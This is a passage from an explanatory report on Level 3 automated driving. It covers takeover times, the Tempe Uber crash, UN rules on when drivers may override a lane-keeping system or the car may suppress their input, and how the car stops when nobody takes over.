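The British report is the most detailed recent test of the 10 seconds. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University put 97 people in driving simulators for eight short trips each. The car was either approaching motorway roadworks at 68 mph or travelling at 37 mph in congestion that cleared. After two to four minutes of automated driving, in which the participants read, ate, drank, did a puzzle, used a phone or did nothing, the car requested a takeover. The researchers asked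 participants to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe". Participants had up to 30 seconds to do this and were not told about the 10 seconds.

Mean takeover times were around 3 to 5 seconds. The shortest was 0.7 seconds, after drinking water, and the longest was 24.4 seconds, after reading a magazine.

The estimates below give the rough share of drivers in the UCL simulator who had not taken over at each limit. Any use of the wheel or pedals counted as taking over. The estimates were calculated from the published means and standard deviations, assuming that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution. This distribution is a common choice for skewed data like these, and it gives medians close to the published ones.

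| Activity before the request | Mean (s) | Published median (s) | Estimated share over 4 s | Estimated share over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, in congestion | 3.08 | 2.44 | 23% | 3% |
| Drinking water | 3.11 | 2.40 | 23% | 1% |
| Reading a magazine | 4.33 | 3.50 | 41% | 6% |
| Playing Tetris on a handheld phone | 4.58 | 3.74 | 46% | 6% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.43 | 4.04 | 49% | 2% |

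Four seconds would clearly have been too short for a Level 3 system, since nearly half of the occupied drivers were still not in control. With 10 seconds, the share falls to between 1 and 6%. The 10-second figures are less reliable because they depend on the tail of the distribution, where there are few observations. They may also be too low for real traffic, because these drivers had given up control only a few minutes earlier and knew that a request was coming. The Dutch raised this objection in 2015.

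A driver who takes 12 seconds to take over will not necessarily crash. The British report describes 10 seconds as the limit within which the person must take over, but in the UN regulation it is only the minimum time the car normally waits before it begins to stop. If the driver is slow, the car makes an unwanted stop on a motorway, which is hazardous but much less so than a car with nobody driving it.

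Taking over too early may be the bigger problem, and a longer time budget does not help with that. At UCL, only 12% of Tetris players had stopped playing and put the phone away when they took over. The rest started driving with the game still running, and some glanced back at it or tried again to turn it off. This partly explains why their times were not longer. At Loughborough, where drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher handed over control, the share was 83%, so the result may depend heavily on the set-up. People reading a magazine put it away in more than 90% of cases at both sites.

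Participants seldom looked in the mirrors after the request and mainly watched the road and the speedometer. About 17% at UCL and 10% at Loughborough did not reach the speed the situation called for within 30 seconds, which suggests they had not worked out why the car had handed over. The Department for Transport report concludes that the variation raises concerns about whether 10 seconds is adequate, and recommends clearer instructions on what a safe takeover involves. Telling drivers to put the phone down first would probably make takeovers slower but better.

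### Evidence from real cars

Simulators may exaggerate or understate the difficulty of taking over, and there is little other evidence. Liang and colleagues mention 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, with an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds. But those cars were being tested, and the drivers were presumably professionals watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how long someone reading a newspaper would need.

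Pipkorn and colleagues ran a more realistic test with a Volvo on a Swedish test track. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car, so it appeared to drive itself. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car 3 seconds away. Of the 48 drivers in the analysis, 17 had received a takeover request 9 seconds before they would reach the obstacle, and 16 had received one 18 seconds before. The other 15 had been driving with ordinary adaptive cruise control.

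None of the drivers crashed. They took about as long to look up, grip the wheel and switch off the automation whether they had 9 or 18 seconds, but those with 18 began to brake earlier, some before they could see the obstacle. Those with 18 seconds were also quicker than the drivers with cruise control, while those with 9 were slightly slower. This is the best evidence that around 10 seconds' notice can work. But all the participants were Volvo employees, and the request always came before the hazard was visible, which is not always possible when a car detects roadworks late.

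In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, into real traffic jams. The assessors sat in the back of a car with dummy controls and a screen in place of a windscreen, while a professional driver drove. They were allowed to look away, but most kept watching the traffic and tried to work out the reason for each takeover request. That is encouraging, but they were experts on a short trip who had agreed to talk through everything they noticed, and the experiment did not test whether they could have driven safely after 10 seconds. The paper also cites a 2024 on-road study in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to start looking at the road as much as they do when driving manually.

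Data from drivers who have bought a Level 3 car would be more useful. Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW have all sold such cars, but Hua and colleagues found that little is known about how safe the systems are on the road or what part they play in collisions. They also found that researchers disagree about whether 10 seconds is enough. One 2025 study concluded that it was for a simple blockage, while Kuehn and colleagues thought it could be too short for someone reading or working on a tablet. Gaspar, in a paper for a 2023 vehicle safety conference, wrote that research had not yet established how much time was enough for the traffic-jam systems then close to production.

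On this evidence, 10 seconds is a defensible minimum for getting most drivers back to the controls, and considerably better than 4 seconds. The claim that most drivers understand the traffic by then has much weaker support, and several of the measurements contradict it.

Increasing a fixed time budget would not necessarily improve takeovers. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that outcomes improve as the budget rises above the driver's takeover time but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. The UN regulation already allows this, as long as the resulting budget is at least 10 seconds.

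### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system that Uber was developing. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and step in if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

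- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The system detects Herzberg. It classifies her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discards her earlier movements when predicting her path.
- **1.2 seconds:** The system recognises that a collision is imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.
- **0.2 seconds:** The system starts to slow the car gently and sounds an alert.
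- **0.02 seconds:** The operator takes hold of the steering wheel.
- **0.7 seconds after impact:** She brakes.

The car was travelling at about 39 mph (63 km/h), so it covered roughly 3.5 metres between the alert and the impact. None of the experiments above suggests that anyone could have used a warning that short.

The operator had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

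Herzberg's death is not evidence for or against the 10 seconds, because the operator was not a Level 3 driver with permission to look away and the car was a prototype. But a takeover request when the system first detected her would have come 5.6 seconds before impact, longer than the average takeover time in most of the studies. The system did not give one because it had not detected that it was in difficulty. A time budget only helps if the system detects that it needs the driver, so its value depends heavily on the UN requirement that an ALKS recognise every situation that calls for a handover.

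Uber relied on the operator's constant attention instead. Pipkorn and colleagues report that in a 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues, about a third of drivers crashed into a stationary dummy car after supervising a nearly perfect Level 2 system for half an hour. Many of them had expected the car to deal with it. The Swedish drivers in the later study met the same obstacle after half an hour in which they had not needed to watch the road, and all of them avoided it. They had received a clear request to take over, while the earlier group had received no warning. This is the obvious explanation for the difference, but comparing two separate experiments cannot confirm it.

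### Bainbridge's ironies

The general explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a short 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the German Ethics Commission cited in its report. Bainbridge was writing mainly about people who supervise industrial processes. She argued that designers automate a job because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

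People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens. Taking over is also difficult, because operators who rarely control the process by hand lose skill. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the machine hands over, so the job then requires more skill than usual.

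Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that operators in manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while the driver of an ALKS car may have 10 seconds to do so.

Level 3 deals with the first of these problems by no longer requiring the driver to monitor. It does not deal with the loss of skill or the missing picture of the situation, and better automation could make both worse, because a driver who gets a takeover request twice a year has little chance to practise. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite some evidence that practice helps, from on-road studies in which people responded faster over several rides. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, those that seldom need a person to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training. The Dutch experiment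 with driving assessors was a small step in that direction, as it was meant to help licensing authorities decide how to examine drivers on the use of an ALKS.

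## When the driver overrides the vehicle

Drivers can also take control without a request from the car, because they have seen something the system missed or because they would rather drive. For assistance systems, whose drivers are already watching the road, the UN rules limit how much force a driver needs to override the steering. For Level 3 systems, whose drivers may be reading, the rules also have to prevent accidental overrides.

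### The 50-newton limit

UN Regulation No. 79, on steering, covers systems that help with steering while the driver remains in "primary control". Paragraph 5.1.6 requires that the driver be able to override any such system at any time by a deliberate action. The regulation's introduction gives the example of a driver who has to avoid an unforeseen object in the road.

The November 2018 version limits the force that a driver may need to apply to the steering wheel to 50 newtons, about the force it takes to hold up a 5-kilogram weight. The limit depends on the function:

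| Function | What it does | Most force the driver may need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective steering | Steers briefly, for example against a side wind or to stop the car leaving its lane | 50 N |
| Emergency steering | Steers briefly to avoid a collision or make it less severe | 50 N |
| Lane keeping (category B1) | Helps the driver stay in the lane | 50 N |
| Commanded lane change (category C) | Changes lane when the driver uses the indicator | 50 N |
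| Parking (category A) | Steers at up to 10 km/h | No figure, but the driver can switch it off at any time |

Parking by remote control instead requires the driver to keep pressing the control. The car must stop immediately if they let go, if the signal fails or if someone opens a door.

Fifty newtons is the upper limit on the force needed to override the steering, so a manufacturer may build a system that yields to a much lighter pull. Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces the test. The system steers the car around a marked curve at 80 to 90% of the highest sideways acceleration that the manufacturer has specified. The test driver then pulls the wheel until the car leaves its lane, and the car passes if this takes less than 50 newtons. Testing near the system's limit makes sense because the system is likely to steer hardest there. For other conditions, the manufacturer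 only has to supply documents.

The evidence for the 50-newton limit came largely from industry. The carmakers' association OICA asked for objective thresholds in place of a vague ban on "excessive intervention" (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions*, 2016). Korea submitted a paper on steering effort in June 2017, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That August, OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA reported a bench test in which every participant agreed that 50 newtons was easy to handle. The two associations concluded that the figure suited all the steering functions under discussion (GlobalAutoRegs' *OICA-CLEPA bench study*). An amendment in October 2018 then introduced the rules for emergency steering and commanded lane changes, with the same limit (GlobalAutoRegs).

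A bench test can show that people are strong enough to turn the wheel, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a startled driver would pull hard enough, and soon enough, against an emergency steering system turning the wheel the other way. The companies that ran the test would also have to meet the limit.

### Off, or only interrupted

The drafters also had to decide what state the system should be in after an override. The UN informal group on automatic steering debated this in January 2016, and the notes are in GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated draft amendment to enable the approval of ACSF > 10 km/h* (2016). Britain asked whether small steering corrections would count as an override. OICA asked whether an override switched the system off or only suspended it. Germany argued that drivers would be confused if the system stayed on while they steered by hand. Both Germany and the Japanese co-chair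 wanted steering to switch the system off in every case, and wanted manufacturers to choose whether braking or other inputs would do so too.

The 2018 rule for commanded lane changes is looser. The system may stay on standby while the driver steers, as long as the driver's input has priority. If the driver overrides the system before the car has started to cross the lane marking, it must cancel the lane change. The driver can also cancel with the indicator. The driver must be able to switch the system off with a single action, and it then stays off until the driver deliberately switches it on again.

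Both approaches can leave the driver mistaken about whether the system is steering. If every steering correction switched the system off, a driver might nudge the wheel, let go and not notice that nothing was steering. If the system stays on, it may start steering again when the driver thinks they have taken over. Either mistake is probably easy to correct for a driver who is watching the road with their hands near the wheel, but it is more serious at Level 3.

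### Telling a decision from a knock

The 50-newton limit does not apply to an ALKS, because Regulation No. 79 excluded systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without confirmation from the driver. Regulation No. 157 sets no figure. The version in force since January 2023 requires a steering input to exceed a "reasonable threshold designed to prevent unintentional override", which must include both a force and a duration. The 50-newton limit stops manufacturers from making an override too hard, whereas this threshold is meant more to stop them from making it too easy.

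The threshold must also vary with the driver's attentiveness, which the system judges from gaze or head movements, as it does during a takeover request. The regulation does not specify whether attentiveness should raise or lower the threshold, but presumably a driver looking at the road should need less force than one looking at a phone. The manufacturer must justify its thresholds to the testing organisation.

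Suppose the woman in the motorway queue turns round to get her bag and her elbow catches the wheel. The push is short, she isn't holding the wheel and she is facing the back seat, so the system should keep driving. If she sees a ladder slide off the lorry ahead, grabs the wheel and turns it, the force lasts longer and she is looking at the road, so the system should let her steer and switch itself off. Intermediate cases are harder, such as a driver who wakes with a start and pulls on the wheel before looking up. In January 2019, OICA and CLEPA gave the UN group a table of criteria for deciding when a driver's action shows an intention to take over (GlobalAutoRegs, *ALKS manual control matrix (version 3)*, 2019). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* lists a companion paper of the same date on takeover requests that the driver triggers.

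In Regulation No. 157, an override is an input that has priority over the system while the system is still active. Overriding the system and switching it off are therefore separate events, though one often leads to the other:

| What the driver does | Effect on the car | Does the system switch off? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the wheel and steers beyond the threshold | The driver's steering has priority | Yes, unless the system suppresses the input |
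| Brakes harder than the system, holding the wheel | The driver's braking has priority | Yes |
| Brakes harder than the system, hands off the wheel | The driver's braking has priority | No, but a takeover request starts |
| Accelerates | The driver's input may have priority | Only if it does and the driver is holding the wheel; otherwise a takeover request starts |
| Uses the indicator | None by itself | No, but a takeover request starts |
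| Uses the dedicated switch | The driver has control | Yes |

The driver's hands matter because if a touch of the brake switched the system off while they were off the wheel, nobody would be steering the car. The accelerator gives the driver less power to override the system than the brake does. Pressing it "may" override the system, but must not cause the system to break the regulation's other requirements, for instance by bringing the car too close to the one in front. Holding the car at a standstill with the brake also counts as an override, so a driver can stop it from moving off.

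Some of this wording may be newer than the regulation. In September 2020, three months after the vote, OICA presented proposed clarifications that included the paragraph on switching off by steering, braking or accelerating (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*).

### From the Vienna Convention to Article 34bis

Both regulations were written under an older rule, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver and states that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". By 2013 the control requirement had raised doubts about driver assistance, since a car that brakes or steers by itself is arguably not under the driver's control.

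GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* includes an extract from the report of WP.29's meeting that June. Germany had submitted one paper, OICA another, and Belgium, France, Italy, Sweden and the United States a third. WP.29 found that the German and OICA papers agreed in principle and invited Germany and OICA to write a joint proposal for WP.1, which administers the convention. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014) contains the formal amendment proposal that followed.

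IOL's *Cars could be driving solo soon* reported that Germany, Italy and France had pushed for the amendment, and that their luxury carmakers hoped to overtake American technology companies. Daimler's head of research, Thomas Weber, welcomed it because the existing rules allowed him to take his hands off the wheel only "to a limited extent". The UN notified the parties on 23 September 2014, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and the amendment was to take effect in spring 2016 if none of them objected.

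The amendment took effect on 23 March 2016. The convention then allowed systems that take over driving tasks if they conform to the UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off, as explained in International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*. A system that no UN regulation covers must let the driver override it or switch it off. For a system that meets a UN regulation, the convention requires neither, so the driver's power to override depends on the regulation. The drafters of Regulation No. 157 could therefore make exceptions to override without amending the convention again.

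The amendment dealt with the driver's ability to control the car and kept the requirement to have a driver. It was unclear whether the amendment covered Level 3. WG2, a European Union working group, thought it "seems sufficient for upcoming systems" but called Level 3 a special challenge. The group recommended that member states settle at the UN whether the new provisions included Levels 3 and 4 as long as a driver could take control.

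Eight countries, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed Article 34bis in the United Nations' *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020). The article treats the convention's requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle is using an automated driving system, provided the system complies with the domestic and international technical rules that apply in the country and with the country's own law on operating such vehicles. The UK government (2021) called this method "deeming" in a memorandum on the amendment. The article has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

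Article 34bis does not mention override. A country can therefore allow a car with nobody in the driver's seat, or require somebody to be able to take the wheel. That choice applies only on its own territory, and no country has to admit automated vehicles just because its neighbour does. The explanatory memorandum adds that the article does not apply to the systems covered by the 2016 amendment, so the option of override or an off switch remains for those systems.

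Article 34bis changed little for the woman in the queue. Her power to take the wheel came from Regulation No. 157 and, in Germany, from section 1a of the Road Traffic Act. The article matters more for vehicles that have nobody to override them.

### The Commission on overruling the machine

None of these texts explains why a person should be able to overrule a machine that drives better. The Ethics Commission took up the question in a short section of its 2017 report headed "Overruling by humans". It was thinking of a driver who can hand over parts of a journey to the car, and it raised three issues:

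- how far the rules should prevent the driver from resuming control voluntarily
- whether drivers have an ethical duty not to drive if staying out of it would be safer
- whether, conversely, ultimate responsibility should remain with the human until accidents can be ruled out with complete certainty.

The Commission's answer starts from personal autonomy, which it took to include the freedom to make "objectively unreasonable" decisions, such as driving more aggressively or exceeding the advisory speed limit. In its view, a government would not be treating people as mature citizens if it imposed inescapable rules on large areas of life for their own good and suppressed deviant behaviour in advance. The Commission thought that even well-meant "states of safety" could undermine a liberal society if they were absolute. It had the same worry about schemes that only appear voluntary, such as car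 insurance priced by how a person drives.

It concluded that trade-offs between safety and freedom need a democratic process that respects fundamental rights, and that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom".

The Commission rejected an absolute priority for safety without giving one to freedom. A parliament that weighed the two properly could still forbid override in some situations without contradicting the section. The section does not directly answer the third question, although its reasoning would be hard to reconcile with a rule that kept people responsible for a machine they could not realistically supervise.

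Elsewhere in its report, the Commission accepted systems that warn a tired driver but was much more critical of systems whose commands a driver has to obey, such as a car that will not start because the driver has not taken a break. It compared such a car to a care robot that forces patients to take their medication. It also held that a general gain in safety could not by itself justify making automated driving compulsory.

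### Risk to other people

The argument is weakest where the driver's decisions endanger other people. A care robot's patient who refuses a pill mainly endangers himself, but a tired driver may kill somebody on a zebra crossing, and the aggressive driving style also puts others at risk. Respect for a person's unreasonable decisions is a good reason to let them risk their own life, but a weaker reason to let them impose risks on people who have had no say.

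The section on overruling does not answer this objection. The Commission's rules come closest to doing so. Rule 4 calls for a balance between the greatest possible freedom of choice and "the freedom of others and their safety". Rule 9 forbids those who create mobility risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. The Commission wrote it for unavoidable crashes, but its reasoning also applies to override. Rule 2 adds to the difficulty because it allows automated systems to be licensed only if they promise less harm than human driving. A driver who overrides a system that meets this standard, for no particular reason, is on average replacing a safer driver with a more dangerous one.

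One defence of the Commission's position is that society already accepts this kind of risk. Anyone with a licence may drive an ordinary car, though each trip endangers others. It would be odd to forbid the woman in the queue to steer her car while the man in the next lane may steer his fifteen-year-old hatchback. On this view, a ban on override would need the same justification as a ban on manual driving, which hardly anyone was proposing in 2017.

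The defence works for someone who calmly decides to drive the rest of the way, but less well for someone who looks up from a newspaper and turns the wheel. That driver is more dangerous than one who has been driving all along, because they do not yet know what is around them. In a 2024 simulator study of interventions that drivers started themselves, the Japan Automobile Research Institute showed that an unrequested override can itself create danger.

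One likely reason is that a driver who overrides by steering is in control as soon as the input passes the threshold, with no time to look around first. A driver answering a takeover request can check the mirrors while the car keeps driving.

The safety argument for override is probably stronger than the argument from autonomy. A system that is safer on average can still be wrong in a particular case, and the driver may see what it has missed. Regulation No. 79 implies this reason when it mentions an unforeseen object in the road. In Tempe, an operator who had been watching the road could have braked without waiting for an alert from Uber's system.

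The two arguments support different exceptions. If override is meant to protect the driver's freedom, the rules should limit it only where other people are at risk, so they should allow a driver to make the unreasonable decision to steer towards an empty ditch. If it is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, the rules can limit it wherever the driver is clearly the one making the mistake.

### When the car may refuse

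Regulation No. 157 has an exception of the second kind. Paragraph 6.3.6 lets the system reduce or suppress the effect of a driver's input on any control (steering, braking or accelerating) if it has detected an imminent collision risk "due to this driver input", whether the danger is to the driver or to someone else. If the woman in the queue starts to steer into the path of a motorcycle, the car may hold its course. A suppressed steering input does not switch the system off, so the system keeps driving.

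The regulation defines a collision risk as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the collision. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, that means a distance of about 28 metres at 60 km/h, or 1.7 seconds of travel. At 130 km/h it is about 130 metres, or 3.6 seconds. The higher speed limit therefore roughly doubled the time in which the system may block a driver's input.

There are two exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking to avoid a crash, the system may delay switching off until the imminent risk has passed. After a severe fault in the system or the vehicle, the system may follow different rules for override and switching off. The manufacturer must declare these rules, and the testing organisation must assess them.

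These exceptions fit poorly with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system "at any time". The original text, as reproduced by Lexploria, has the same sentence in its introduction. The detailed paragraph presumably prevails, since it applies "notwithstanding" the ordinary rules on override. Regulation No. 79 is stricter about emergency steering, because a force of 50 newtons must be enough to override that function even while it is steering away from a collision. The difference is understandable, since a driver using an assistance system should be watching the road and an ALKS driver may not be.

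The idea of suppressing a driver's input dates from January 2019 at the latest. The first dated record of it is in GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2019), which covers a meeting held from 28 January to 1 February 2019. The group's co-chair reported a "challenge" with vehicles that would not carry out all of the driver's inputs. The example was an unintended action by the driver, and the group wanted to discuss the matter with WP.1. "Human driver priority" was already a topic in the draft requirements for long-duration lane keeping in May 2018, when Germany proposed changes to them, and OICA and CLEPA commented on the German proposals under the same heading in June (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2018)). Suppression may plausibly have come up in that exchange.

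Paragraph 6.3.6 goes further than that example because it also covers deliberate actions. Unlike ignoring an elbow on the wheel, refusing a deliberate turn takes control away from a driver who means to steer, even if only for a second or two. This is also hard to reconcile with the German requirement that the driver can override the system or switch it off at any time. The off switch may not work during an emergency manoeuvre, so a manufacturer cannot necessarily point to it as a defence.

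The refusal will usually be right. A car that has been tracking the next lane for ten minutes has more information about the motorcycle than a driver who has just looked up. But it relies on the same sensors and software that the driver may be trying to correct. Suppose a car is coming the wrong way down the motorway and the system has not detected it. The driver swerves towards the crash barrier, since scraping it is better than a head-on collision. The system detects the barrier, predicts that the driver's input will cause a collision, and may suppress it. Pulling harder on the wheel may not help, because the exception applies regardless of force. The dedicated switch might help, but the driver would have very little time to find it.

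## What the vehicle does when nobody takes over

A driver who has fainted can't override the car or answer its takeover request, so the car has to end the trip by itself. The minimal-risk manoeuvre can go wrong if the car hits somebody on its way to a safe place. The minimal risk condition in which the manoeuvre ends can also be unsafe, since the car may stop smoothly in a dangerous place.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

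The early texts disagreed on whether the car had to stop. In its 2017 guidance, NHTSA used SAE's then-current definition of a minimal risk condition, a "low-risk operating condition" that the system resorts to when it fails or the driver does not respond. For a Level 3 car, NHTSA thought that handing control to a receptive driver could count as moving to this condition.

Eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and Intel, took a similar view in a 2019 white paper. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, summarises their example of a motorway system that drives at up to 130 km/h. The system has three possible minimal risk conditions: the driver has taken over, the car is continuing at a reduced speed of 80 km/h, or the car has stopped in its lane. If the problem goes away, the car can return to normal operation.

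In 2021, SAE narrowed its definition of "minimal risk condition" to a "stable, stopped condition". The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) paraphrased this as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped, but still found the term ambiguous. Two examples in *Minimal risk condition*, a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, show how much the definition leaves open. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may drive to the hard shoulder and stop gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) may have to stop immediately.

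The German Ethics Commission used a stronger term in its Rule 19, which requires a vehicle in an emergency to enter a "safe condition" without human assistance. The Commission put the term in quotation marks and called for a harmonised definition, evidently aware that none existed.

Section 4 of the Commission's report uses the more modest term "minimal risk condition" and explains why the vehicle must reach it on its own. If there is no time for the usual transitional period, the vehicle must keep control "by way of exception", provided that this is safest for its users and everyone else involved. Without the exception, a car could hand over control a fraction of a second before a crash and leave the driver responsible for a crash they could not prevent. The Commission did not say whether the driver may still override the car while it is stopping.

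The carmakers' definition at the UN did not cover this case. *Revised OICA-CLEPA input concerning automated steering transition demand* (2015), presented at the Tokyo meeting that November, set out the basic idea of a takeover request followed by a minimal-risk manoeuvre. OICA and CLEPA's 2018 definition, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, described the manoeuvre as a response "to ensure vehicle safety in the absence of a driver response". Under that wording, the car must issue a takeover request and wait for a response before it begins the manoeuvre.

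Under Regulation No. 157, a minimal-risk manoeuvre follows either an unanswered takeover request or a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. The manoeuvre is aimed at "minimising risks in traffic", a phrase that includes people outside the car more clearly than "vehicle safety" does.

The regulation also requires more of a Level 3 car than the other texts do. According to Karakaya, SAE's scale allows a Level 3 system to perform the manoeuvre but does not require it. NHTSA advised that if there is no sign of a receptive driver, a Level 3 system should keep reducing the risks it can manage, which "may include" slowing down or stopping. NHTSA used "must" only for systems at higher levels of automation, which had to reach a minimal risk condition unaided, and even that guidance was voluntary.

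### How an ALKS stops

The car first has to establish that nobody has responded. UNECE counts only switching the system off as a response, so a driver who looks up, sees that the car is handling the situation and waits has not responded. This means the car does not need to determine whether the driver is asleep, ill or slow. It may start the manoeuvre once the 10 seconds are up. The manufacturer must declare which severe failures trigger the manoeuvre immediately.

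The car then brakes. Karakaya gives 4 m/s² as the maximum, but paragraph 5.5.2 only requires the system to slow the car "with an aim" of demanding no more than that. The system may brake harder for a very short time, for example to jolt the driver into paying attention, or after a severe failure. A demand above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, which has its own rules. Most cars can brake about twice as hard as 4 m/s² on a dry road, so the limit gives drivers behind a better chance to react.

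At constant deceleration, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, and the stopping time is the speed divided by the deceleration. The table also shows a gentler stop, because the regulation does not set a minimum:

| Speed at the start | At 4 m/s² | At 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 35 m in 4.2 seconds | 69 m in 8.3 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 163 m in 9.0 seconds | 326 m in 18.1 seconds |

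At 130 km/h, a car is travelling a little over twice as fast as at 60 km/h but needs nearly five times the distance to stop. Karakaya puts the time from the request to a standstill at about 14 seconds from 60 km/h and 19 seconds from 130 km/h, including the 10 seconds after the request. These are roughly the shortest times to expect when nothing has failed, since a manufacturer may wait longer or brake more gently. Gentle braking surprises fewer drivers behind, but it keeps a car with an unresponsive driver moving for longer.

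While it slows, the car has to choose where to stop. The regulation lists an emergency lane, the hard shoulder, the ground beside the road, the slowest lane and the car's own lane as examples of a "target stop area", but does not rank them. The car must choose the place that offers "the greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", taking account of traffic, the surroundings and any failures. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own. NHTSA preferred a stop outside an active lane of traffic, which it had qualified in 2016 with "assuming availability".

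The hazard lights come on when the minimal-risk manoeuvre starts. During a lane change, the indicators replace them to show drivers behind which way the car is going. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN expert group later agreed in principle that automated vehicles in general should signal the start of such a manoeuvre to other road users.

The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre, in the same ways as during the request. If nobody does, the car stops and the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off by hand, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver cannot use the ALKS again until they restart the engine.

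An emergency manoeuvre ends differently from a minimal-risk manoeuvre. If an ALKS brakes hard because another car has cut in, it carries on afterwards and may drive off again by itself. This makes sense because the system has just worked, whereas a minimal-risk manoeuvre means that the driver or the technology has failed. The rules on minimal-risk manoeuvres do not require the car to call for help, which is a surprising gap if the driver has had a heart attack.

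### Lane changes and the 130 km/h limit

The original regulation did not allow an ALKS to change lanes, so a minimal-risk manoeuvre normally ended in the lane where it began. Stopping there is tolerable at up to 60 km/h in a motorway queue, where the traffic behind is slow and probably expects to stop, but much more dangerous on a clear road.

The amendment adopted in 2022 allowed the higher speed, up to 130 km/h, only for systems that can change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre, as Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain. Because the condition only requires the ability to change lanes, the faster car may still stop in a live lane if the shoulder is blocked or there is no gap in the traffic.

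UNECE allows a lane change during a minimal-risk manoeuvre only if it can be expected to minimise the risk to the people in the car and to others. The car should slow down first where appropriate, and it normally has to wait 3 seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes. It may change lanes sooner if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end, or if the lane change would be no more critical than an ordinary one.

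The car may also make other drivers brake harder, and leave them less room, than usual. In an ordinary lane change, it must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3.0 m/s², and the gap between them must never fall below the distance the car covers in one second. During a minimal-risk manoeuvre, these limits become targets. The braking target is 3.7 m/s² and, if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the shoulder, the gap target is half a second, or 14 metres at 100 km/h. The drafters evidently accepted inconvenience and slight danger to one driver to avoid leaving an obstacle in front of many others.

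Even if the car detects nothing approaching on the hard shoulder, it must assume that a vehicle is there, just beyond the range of its rear sensors. It assumes that this vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h or 40 km/h faster than the car itself, whichever is slower. If the shoulder is too narrow for the whole car, the car may stop across the lane marking, with part of it still in the traffic lane.

### Drivers who respond but should not

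NHTSA's fallback element, unlike the UN text, advises designers to take into account that, "despite laws and regulations to the contrary", drivers may be inattentive, drowsy, drunk or otherwise impaired. It also advises them to consider the mistakes that drivers make during and after the handover.

The UN rules deal well with a sleeping driver but less well with a drunk one. A drunk driver who wakes up, takes hold of the wheel and looks at the road has met the conditions for switching the system off, because those conditions don't include a test for alcohol. The minimal-risk manoeuvre then ends, and the drunk driver takes control of the car. A car that refused such a driver would need a reliable way to recognise them, and would come close to the kind of control over people that the Commission criticised.

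Sober drivers can also make the manoeuvre more dangerous. Karakaya ran four studies of this phase and found that drivers often wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car was carrying out, and that this was the main reason they intervened. A driver who sees an obstacle ahead may want to steer round it and carry on while the car is braking to a stop. The worst case is when the driver and the car steer in opposite directions.

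One of the studies looked at whether blocking the driver's input would reduce the risk of a collision, and another tested a head-up display that supported the driver's decision. Karakaya concluded that such measures can reduce the risk in some circumstances, for example when the support is based on the traffic in neighbouring lanes. SAE allows designers of Level 4 systems to prevent the user from taking over if this makes a crash less likely. An ALKS may suppress an input only if that input would itself cause a collision.

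### Stopped in a live lane

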